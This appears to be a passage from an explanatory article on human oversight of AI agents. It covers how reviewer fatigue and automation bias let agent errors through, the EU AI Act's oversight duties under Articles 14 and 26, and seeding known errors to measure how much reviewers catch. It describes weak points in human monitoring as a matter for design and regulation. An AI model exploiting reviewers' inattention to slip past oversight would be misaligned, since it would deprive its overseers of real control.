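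The evidence on attention complicates this distinction. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches a share $d$ of the failures, then $0.1\times(1-d)$ of all tasks still go wrong. A careful reviewer who catches nine failures in ten reduces the failure rate to 1%. One who catches 5% of them, as the testers did late in their sessions, reduces it to 9.5%, so the assistant is officially reviewed but fails almost as often as an unattended one. A company that relies on human review therefore needs to know $d$ as well as the agent's success rate.

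No member of the clinic's staff checks the dental receptionist's bookings before they enter the diary. Joanne hears a read-back, but that lets her check only the model's description of the booking. If the clinic's own software texted her the details from the diary, she could check the booking itself. At a clinic that takes 200 bookings a week, a receptionist with a 95% success rate would get ten wrong, so even an imperfect check by patients would be valuable.

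### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, a category the Act defines mainly by use. It includes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who gets into a school. An assistant that books tables and dental check-ups is normally not high-risk, but an AI medical receptionist that also decided which emergency patients to treat first could be, because the Act lists emergency triage.

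Most of Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risks, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
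- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that bought a triage system would have this duty. Joanne would have no duty under either article, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

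Under the Act, most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

Article 14 requires human approval of each action only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a provider could combine automatic checks with a stop control and occasional approval, as long as the oversight is effective.

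The Act does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much by the fiftieth request of the day. A hospital or an employer could measure how often its staff catch errors by occasionally slipping a known error into the queue, as Anthropic did.
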